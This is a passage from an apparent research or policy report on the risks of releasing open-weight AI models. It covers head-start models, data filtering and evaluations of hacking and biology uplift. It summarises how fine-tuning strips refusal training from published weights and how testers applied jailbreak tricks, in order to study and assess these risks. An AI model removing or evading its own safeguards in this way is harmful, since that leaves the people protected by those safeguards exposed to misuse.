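If defenders need six months on average (μ = 2), attackers work at the baseline rate of 0.95, and the head start is half a year, defenders have about a 52% chance of succeeding. Attackers have about a 25% chance of finding a substitute first. In the remaining 23% of cases, neither side has finished when the developer publishes.

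Doubling the head start to a year raises the chance of success to 64%, while doubling the defenders' speed instead raises it to 74%. Even an unlimited head start would raise it to only 68% if defenders worked at their original speed. A developer that wants defender-first access to work may therefore gain more by helping defenders write and install fixes than by delaying publication. In one of Commey's examples, slow defenders (μ = 0.5) face fast attackers (λ = 4), and a year's head start works only 11% of the time.

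*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the same head start as a race over individual software flaws. Each week, an attacker can try to find a flaw, build an exploit for it or use the exploit. A defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it everywhere. Attackers can also work backwards from a shipped patch to the flaw. The AI developer can give a new model to both sides, to defenders first, or to neither.

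Each side's average time is the sum of 1/κ over its steps, where κ is the chance that a step succeeds in a given week. The table applies this formula to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, but leaves out the shortcut through a shipped patch.

| What the developer does with Mythos Preview | Attackers have an exploit | Defenders ship a patch | Who finishes first on average |
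|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it to both sides | After 7.1 weeks | After 10.2 weeks | Attackers, by 3.1 weeks |
| Gives it to defenders only | After 11.7 weeks | After 10.2 weeks | Defenders, by 1.5 weeks |
| Gives it to neither | After 11.7 weeks | After 13.2 weeks | Attackers, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides a better model speeds up both, but attackers have fewer steps to complete. Landolt and colleagues found that as the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the share of rounds in which attackers struck rose from 27% to 34%, while defenders' welfare barely changed. Giving defenders access first was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on which new model it was releasing. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks when there were two flaws.

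These results depend on rates that nobody measured. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the rates from test results. They varied the estimates across simulations but always assumed that attackers could not get the new model, or an equivalent, during the head start. At Commey's baseline rate, attackers would find a substitute within 24 weeks about 35% of the time.

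### From withholding to never training

In the game that Landolt and colleagues designed, giving the AI model to neither side works equally well whether the developer has locked up the finished weights or never trained the model. Nobody in the game can steal weights or build a rival model. Commey's model allows for such routes but combines them in a single rate, and it assumes the developer already has the AI model. Commey suggests separating the routes in future work. The following calculation, which does not appear in Commey's paper, extends Commey's model to separate them in the simplest way.

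Suppose attackers can get a withheld model's capability either from the model itself, by theft or distillation, or from a rival's model. If the two routes are independent, their rates add up:

λ = λ(theft and distillation) + λ(rival development)

If a developer never trains the model, attackers can't steal or distill it, but they can still get the capability through rival development. Suppose attackers acquire the capability at a baseline rate of 0.95 per year, with theft and distillation contributing 0.25. Removing those two routes lowers the rate to 0.70 per year and raises the average wait from 1.05 to 1.43 years. The chance that attackers have the capability within a year falls from 61% to 50%.

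The benefit depends almost entirely on that split, as the next table shows.

| Part of the 0.95 due to theft and distillation | Average wait if the model is never trained | Extra delay compared with withholding | Chance that attackers have the capability within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.11 years | 3 weeks | 59% |
| 0.25 | 1.43 years | 4.5 months | 50% |
| 0.50 | 2.22 years | 14 months | 36% |
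| 0.75 | 5 years | 47 months | 18% |

A state with its own AI developers belongs near the top of the table because it has another fast route to similar capabilities. A criminal group that could buy stolen weights but depends on others to train models belongs in a lower row.

Cancelling also takes the model away from defenders. A developer that withholds the weights can still let selected defenders use the model for as long as it likes. With μ = 2 and λ = 0.95, those defenders have protection in place before attackers get the capability 68% of the time. If nobody trains the model, defenders must find a substitute before they can start building protection. If each side finds one at a rate of 0.70, defenders find one first in half of cases, and in 74% of those they finish their protection before attackers find one. In this example, cancelling delays attackers by another 4.5 months but lowers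 the chance that defenders are ready in time from 68% to about 37%.

That comparison is somewhat biased against training control, because selected defenders are often large organisations that would find a substitute faster than the average defender. It also leaves out the value of the delay itself, which is all that matters where no defence exists.

A rule that covers rivals can delay attackers longer than one company's decision to cancel its model. If a rule halved the rate of rival development from 0.70 to 0.35 while the first developer kept its model but withheld the weights, attackers would wait 1.67 years on average, compared with 1.43 years if only that developer cancelled. If the developer cancelled as well, they would wait 2.86 years. If rivals obeyed it, a ban on publishing weights would also slow attackers who cannot train models themselves, even without a limit on training, because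 those attackers depend on a rival publishing or losing its weights.

### When attackers gain more than defenders

Whether a few extra months are worth the loss to defenders depends on how well people can defend against the misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. On the attackers' side, they consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Attackers gain most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it themselves.

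In Commey's terms, these attackers have a high q and a low λ. The zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight helps highly capable groups that narrowly missed finding it, while code helps less skilled ones. Shevlane and Dafoe expected weights to be especially useful to people who cannot afford the training run. As training becomes more expensive, this group grows, and both release control and training control can withhold more from it.

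On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether a defence exists, how many people will work on it, and how hard it is to spread. Software flaws are comparatively easy to defend against, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. But some viruses resist vaccination, and knowing how to build a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Many misuses of AI are also hard to defend against, because they exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices.

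A head start of any length helps little against such misuse because defenders have no fix to install. The case for never training a model is therefore stronger if the model would help people make a dangerous virus than if it would find software flaws. Defenders lose less when a developer cancels the virus model, and any delay to attackers is a net gain if the harm avoided outweighs the value of the model's other uses.

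Shevlane and Dafoe also reject part of the reasoning behind Commey's rate λ, which includes rivals' releases. They think researchers deciding whether to publish should disregard the common argument that publication does little harm because somebody else would soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Including rivals' releases is still the right way to predict the effect of one developer's choice when the others will not change theirs.

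Their test separates the two controls more sharply. Suppose three developers could train the model but attackers could not. If all three trained it and withheld the weights, and each copy was exposed to theft and distillation at a rate of 0.25 a year, the combined rate would be 0.75. Attackers would then wait 1.33 years on average, not much longer than the 1.05 years in Commey's baseline. If none of the three trained it, attackers would have no source for the model. Withholding needs good security at every developer, because there are still several sets of weights to steal.

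### The comparison with software flaws

The idea of a protected head start comes from computer security. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, studied how long a coordinator should give a software vendor to release a patch before making a flaw public. The length of this period affects how quickly the vendor works and how good the patch is. According to Landolt and colleagues, the best policy in that model is a deadline that gives the vendor enough time to write a patch but keeps it under pressure, rather than immediate disclosure or permanent secrecy. A period of 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension, became the industry norm.

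Landolt and colleagues list three conditions for this to work. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the vendor must patch it before somebody else finds it, and users must have time to install the update before attackers can work out the flaw from the patch. They argue that AI weakens all three, because it helps attackers find flaws and turn patches into exploits within hours.

The analogy fits a decision about one software flaw better than a decision about a model. A patch ends most of the danger from a flaw, but a model can keep finding new flaws after defenders have fixed the first batch. A disclosure deadline also puts pressure on the one vendor responsible for the fix, while a deadline for publishing a model puts pressure on thousands of organisations, many of which did not receive early access and may not know they need to prepare.

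Training control has no close equivalent in this comparison. A security researcher who decides not to look for a flaw leaves it in the software for others to find. Similarly, a developer that cancels a model good at finding flaws prevents that model from existing, but the flaws remain, and a rival's model may find them later.

### What constant rates leave out

The rate at which rivals supply substitutes should start low and rise, because more efficient training lets more developers reach a given capability over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the "access effect". A constant rate would imply that someone who has waited two years is no closer to a substitute than someone who has just started waiting.

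Assuming a constant rate can therefore understate the chance that a head start works. If attackers could get no substitute for the first 1.05 years and then all got one at once, the average wait would be the same as in Commey's baseline. But with μ = 2, a half-year head start would succeed 63% of the time instead of 52%, and a one-year head start 86% instead of 64%. If theft is most likely soon after training, while the model is still ahead of everything else, assuming a constant rate overstates the chance of success.

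Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But a single open-weight release can give both a substitute on the same day. Defenders then have no chance to finish first, so the 37% calculated above for a model that nobody trains is probably too high. The assumption also rules out attackers learning from one another, but a group that steals a model can share it.

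For a decision about training, the most important omission is uncertainty about the finished model's abilities. A developer deciding whether to start a run has to guess both q, the model's usefulness to each side, and the rate at which rivals will match it. Cancelling the run may also change that rate. It slows rivals by depriving them of outputs they could have copied, but they may hire the project's staff or see a chance to take the lead.

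Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured. They include how long sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each need to get an adequate substitute, how long it takes to turn access into working protection, and how much harm comes from people who could attack only after an easy public release. Measurements of the lag between open and closed models do not provide these numbers, because they compare the dates when models reach a given score, and a group may need much longer to put an available model to use. For example, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, so a small hospital could have downloaded the weights the day they were released in July 2026 and still had no way to run them.

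## Experiments on safeguards in released weights and on what model access adds

Commey assumed in the baseline that safeguards in published weights would keep deterring 62% of casual misuse. Nobody has measured that share, but since 2023 researchers have repeatedly tested how long trained refusals last once outsiders have the weights.

Some early results concerned Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 after training it to refuse harmful requests. Several research groups reported that year that a short, cheap round of fine-tuning undid this training. Users could also weaken the safeguards unintentionally by fine-tuning on harmless material.

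Refusals are easy to undo because a model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, and refusal training mainly changes when it uses that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that describes the effect of refusal training as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Restoring a suppressed ability takes far fewer examples than teaching a new one.

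### How long safeguards last

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance, a safeguard's ability to survive changes to the weights, by counting the fine-tuning steps it withstands. In each step, the program processes a small batch of examples and then adjusts the weights once. Designers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attack the same defences, even the best last only several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes much of the confusion to inconsistent testing, since each research group picks its own attacks and measure of success. It provides a common set of tests and applies them to 21 open-weight models, using nine kinds of tampering.

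Even a safeguard that withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps might not add much time or expense for an attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The few defences that withstood repeated fine-tuning also tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives developers a reason not to use them.

For an organised group, weights published with refusals are therefore worth nearly as much as weights published without them.

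### Tests of open models released in 2026

Newer open models refuse some kinds of requests much more reliably than others. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI had published in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used well-known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws, in which the testers mentioned no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

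These results show what someone can get from the model by prompting alone. CAISI calls them a lower bound because people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals, and CAISI did not test any version altered that way. It also tested the US models with their hosting services' filters switched on, so part of those models' better performance came from being closed.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested Kimi K3 together. They wrote up their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) after Moonshot launched the model on 16 July but before it published the weights. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting exploit development or offensive hacking.

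### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

If later training mostly hides a model's dangerous knowledge, a developer could instead try to keep the model from acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, tested this idea with biology by training several language models from scratch on different versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text).

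To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues used an existing language model to list technical terms from 24,453 documents on subjects relevant to biological weapons. A program then searched the training data and flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9.4% in a final stage that used more specialised text. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless, so the filter removed only about 5% of the documents from that stage. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

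The public multiple-choice test used to measure what the models had learned covers knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Random guessing would score 25% on it, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format that never shows the model the options side by side, and in that format the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and knowledge outside biology.

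They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material.

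Ten thousand steps is still a modest barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. The attack's 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of the number used to train the models. An attacker who did 1% as much training as the developer could use about 18 times as many tokens as the attack did, which the experiment did not test.

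O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material may be the harder part for an attacker. The public test and its document collection reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and its makers chose fairly harmless content. Assembling dangerous material would take more expertise. The expense and expertise required would stop casual users and perhaps many criminal groups, but a state could pay for the work.

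### When the user supplies the missing information

Filtering training data does not prevent a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 biology questions, each easy for a non-expert to answer given the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences the team tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

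This weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who has already found the right paper can read it without a model. A model that finds and combines the sources itself is more worrying. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model that knows nothing about a subject may also search its literature badly. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

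The experiment was also limited to small, text-only models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Even the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the public test, close to the score from always choosing the longest answer, so there was little dangerous knowledge for the filter to keep out. The results don't show how well the method would work on a model a hundred times larger.

Filtering also seems to suppress knowledge better than behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to be abusive without any precise information, whereas it learns a scientific fact from a few documents. If they are right, filtering could help against biological misuse but would do little against fraud, since writing a convincing scam email takes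 only ordinary writing skill. It is less clear whether filtering would help against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

### Shaping a training run instead of stopping it

Data filtering is a training control that still lets the developer train a useful model. It also protects against some of the risks that worry people who would rather cancel the run, because anyone who steals the weights, copies a checkpoint or downloads a published model gets a model that lacks the filtered knowledge.

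Removing this knowledge also takes it away from honest biologists, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward removing too much. For closed models, they suggest that the developer could give trusted users a database of the missing material, which the model would read while answering them. This would combine a training control with a release control, and an outsider would need both the weights and the database.

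Filtering training data takes less foresight than cancelling a run. A developer must decide before pre-training which subjects are dangerous, but it does not have to predict how capable the finished model will be. Casper and colleagues warn that a faulty filter may be discovered only at the end of a long run, when the developer might have to train the model again. Like cancelling a run, filtering at one company does not stop a rival from training on unfiltered data.

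OpenAI had less success with a milder measure. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, it reused an earlier model's filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biological datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction in biological text. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two were about equally good at biology.

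Halving the text is much weaker than dropping every document that contains two suspicious terms, because a model can often learn a fact from the half that remains. The comparison also shows only the effect of the halving, not how well the filter worked. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how developers do it, which they seldom explain in detail.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

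Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also studied how dangerous gpt-oss could become once published. Before releasing it, they trained a nearly finished version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure computing budget who could not build such a model from scratch. Such attackers gain the most when a developer publishes its weights.

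Further training brought the model's refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, Wallace and colleagues also gave it specialist material and practice with a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking contests. They compared the model with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology, they also compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

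| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biological know-how that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
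| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking contests | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from giving the model a browser. Someone who downloads another person's modified copy and connects it to the web could therefore get much of the effect without a large budget. The extra training in hacking barely changed the scores. The model had never refused hacking tasks, and it failed them mostly for general reasons such as poor time management and stopping too early.

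OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already available. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Their biology comparison made gpt-oss look less dangerous, because it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted service. If o3's real safeguards stopped many attackers, publishing a model of similar ability would have helped those attackers more than the scores suggest.

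The hacking results are also out of date. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026.

As with Astra, the weights already existed when OpenAI tested them, so the study could inform only a decision about release.

### A baseline that moves

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a baseline that shifts as new models are released. The company chose the standard and judged the result itself, with no outside oversight of the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Other people have since posted hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with its refusals removed. The next developer can include all of these models in its baseline, so small marginal risks add up over successive releases.

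Wallace and colleagues accept part of this objection. They warn that a series of releases could bring open models to the High level or beyond in this way, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A fixed limit would prevent the drift because it does not depend on what others have published. OpenAI's High level was such a limit, and OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be below it.

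However, a fixed limit loses much of its effect once another developer releases a model that exceeds it, so it works best when every capable developer follows it. Developers have rarely shown whether they meet either standard. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

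### Which methods researchers favour, and what they cannot yet do

UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates the available methods using the best guesses of its own technical researchers. They put two methods near the top, careful selection of training data, which reduces the risk of publishing a model, and full-access audits, which measure that risk before anyone decides on release. In a full-access audit, testers can modify the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The researchers say future work could change their ratings. UK AISI also took part in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, so its high rating of data filtering is not independent support for those experiments.

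UK AISI thinks less of safeguards added by fine-tuning, because attackers can undo current versions in minutes with dozens of examples. It still sees some use for filters supplied with the weights, to guard against accidents and misuse by unskilled people. It also lists not publishing a high-risk model as an option, and calls this potentially a strong defence against many of the risks.

Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems, ranging from the choice of training data to tracing copies after release. One is whether a model can develop a dangerous ability from filtered data by combining facts that are harmless on their own. Another is whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. If either is true, filtering will protect less well as models improve.

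Testing safeguards is also difficult because researchers do not know which modifications to try when they estimate the worst case, and a safeguard that survives one kind may fail against another. Casper and colleagues fear that without common tests, developers could add superficial safeguards that happen to pass. Nobody has worked out how to check the thousands of modified models already on sites such as Hugging Face.

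Some researchers are studying options between publishing the weights and withholding them. A developer could publish part of a model and keep the rest on its own server, so that nobody could run the whole model without the developer's help. It is unclear how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part. A developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form and keep the only means of preparing inputs for them. So far, encryption of this kind is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has. If either method worked for large models, a developer could distribute most of a model and still cut off anyone who misused it.

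### What model access adds for novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly studied how much more people can do with a model than without it, which a model's test scores do not show. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The study randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet without any such models.

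The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. Their tasks used a virus common in gene therapy and together resembled building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The core tasks were to grow cells, assemble DNA and then produce the virus. The only instruction participants received was safety training and a lesson in using language models, so they had to work out the methods themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

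Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate without models, the true rate with them could plausibly be between about 1.6% and 17%. A rough calculation suggests that a trial of this size would reliably detect an increase only if models at least tripled the success rate.

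Other results pointed to a modest benefit:

- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. This narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%.
- People with models finished that task about six days sooner on average.
- Across the four later tasks, a larger share of the people with models completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

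Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models raised the chance of completing the core sequence by a factor of 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). With a baseline of 6.6%, that means a chance of about 8.7% (range 4.6% to 15.5%). For a typical single task, the factor was 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

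The trial is relevant to release control because the models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests, so participants had access closer to that of someone who stole the model than to that of an ordinary customer. If even this access adds little for a novice, neither withholding such a model nor cancelling it prevents much misuse by novices in this kind of work. The result makes a very large benefit from the 2025 models unlikely, but it does not exclude a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people tried.

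It also provides no evidence about people who already have laboratory training, or about groups that share the work. They could have all the manual skill they need but lack one piece of specialist knowledge, so a model might help them more than it helped the undergraduates. They also more closely resemble the organised groups for which the choice between withholding weights and never making them matters most.

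Later models may help novices more than those in the trial, which ended in August 2025. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. Anyone with enough hardware can now download a model that is probably stronger than the trial's models and run it without a classifier.

In the trial, the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. A more accurate model might remove that obstacle, but it might help less with the physical work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and the group with models found them less useful at the end of the trial than in its second week.

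## Measurements of how soon open models match closed ones

The open-closed lag is an estimate of how long a developer can delay misuse by withholding one model's weights. People who cannot steal the weights or trick the hosting service into helping them must wait until somebody publishes the weights of an equally good model.

### How researchers calculate the lag

Researchers pick a test and note each model's score and release date. UK AISI, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, took each leading closed model and counted the months until an open model matched or beat its score. The calculation can also start from the open model, as yaroslavvb (2026) does in *How far behind is open-source AI?*:

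lag = D − T

An open model's lag is the time between the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high and the open model's release. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with a lag of 3.4 months, since GPT-5.4 had reached the same score in March on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests.

An open model can have a short lag of this kind and still score well below the best closed model. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Nobody can calculate a lag for Fable 5 until an open model scores 60, so an average lag leaves out closed models that no open model has matched yet.

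The lag between release dates also understates how long stolen weights can stay ahead of open models. A developer has the weights before it offers the model to customers, and a thief could take them then.

### Lags in general ability

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, much as Ho and colleagues did. The index measures general ability, so a model can rank high on it and still be poor at a particular harmful task. Emberson (2025), in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, found an average lag of about three months from January 2023 to October 2025. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

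The difference between three and four months is too small to show a trend. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, but its uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3 includes the scores of both GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Errors probably affect many models in the same direction, which would make comparisons between them more reliable than the ranges imply, but a lag estimated from one pair of models could still be wrong by months.

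Edwards and Emberson also found that open models scored 8 points lower than the best closed ones on average. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months after GPT-5, scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5. Open models can therefore lag by four months even when the gap in scores equals about eight and a half months of a leading developer's progress.

Other tests give longer lags. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI found a lag of four months on the Artificial Analysis index but up to eight on METR's tests, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. UK AISI says the difference may arise because developers trailing the leaders tune their models more heavily for well-known tests, or because open models struggle more with long tasks.

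CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit the first explanation. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93. On a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview scored 80. The gap may be wider on the private test partly because its tasks are harder, since scores can't differ by much on a test where every model scores above 90.

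*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private tests and concludes that public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can overstate the lag, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by running the weights on its own cloud servers. It also estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier overall.

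### UK AISI's study of hacking

In July 2026, UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the most likely to be the leading open models when they were released.

The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a software flaw, exploiting it or breaking encryption. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, eight would normally need a specialist with over ten years of it, and the rest fall in between. Each model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4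 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and the full attack takes 32 steps from an initial foothold. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

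UK AISI estimated from these results that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months. Its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months. However, the new range fits the better of the two open models more closely than it fits the other, DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was released seven months earlier and had not been among the best at hacking. DeepSeek's lag on that test was therefore at least seven months.

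The lag is also shortest when measured on an open model's release date. On 15 June, the day before Z.AI published GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only one of the two open models available. The closed model it matched on the short tasks, Opus 4.5, was by then almost seven months old.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, on short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help if the model occasionally succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

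UK AISI lists several reasons for caution:

- It did not tune its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.
- It gives the simulated network less weight than the short tasks, because it had few such networks. A model may also stall there because it plans poorly over long periods, even if it has the hacking skill.
- The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.
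- The prices are the developers' own, and UK AISI ran the open models through other hosts.
- The results cover hacking only.

It also does not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on its hosted service on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July.

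They used the same simulated network and ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for stages such as crashing the program. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands on the target. The table combines results from UK AISI and CAISI with details from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

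| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten runs | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a reliable model. If the true rate is 10%, seven runs give a better than even chance of at least one success, but on a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it has initial access.

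The assessment was preliminary. Restrictions in how Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The institutes switched off the hosting safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. For an attacker who cannot get past the safeguards, an open model that scores much lower may still be the most useful one available.

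The eleven days between hosted access and the promised weights gave defenders little advantage. Attackers could also use the hosted service, and the best head start for defenders in simulations by Landolt and colleagues was 24 weeks. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released the weights under a licence that lets people modify and redistribute them.

### GLM-5.3 and later tests

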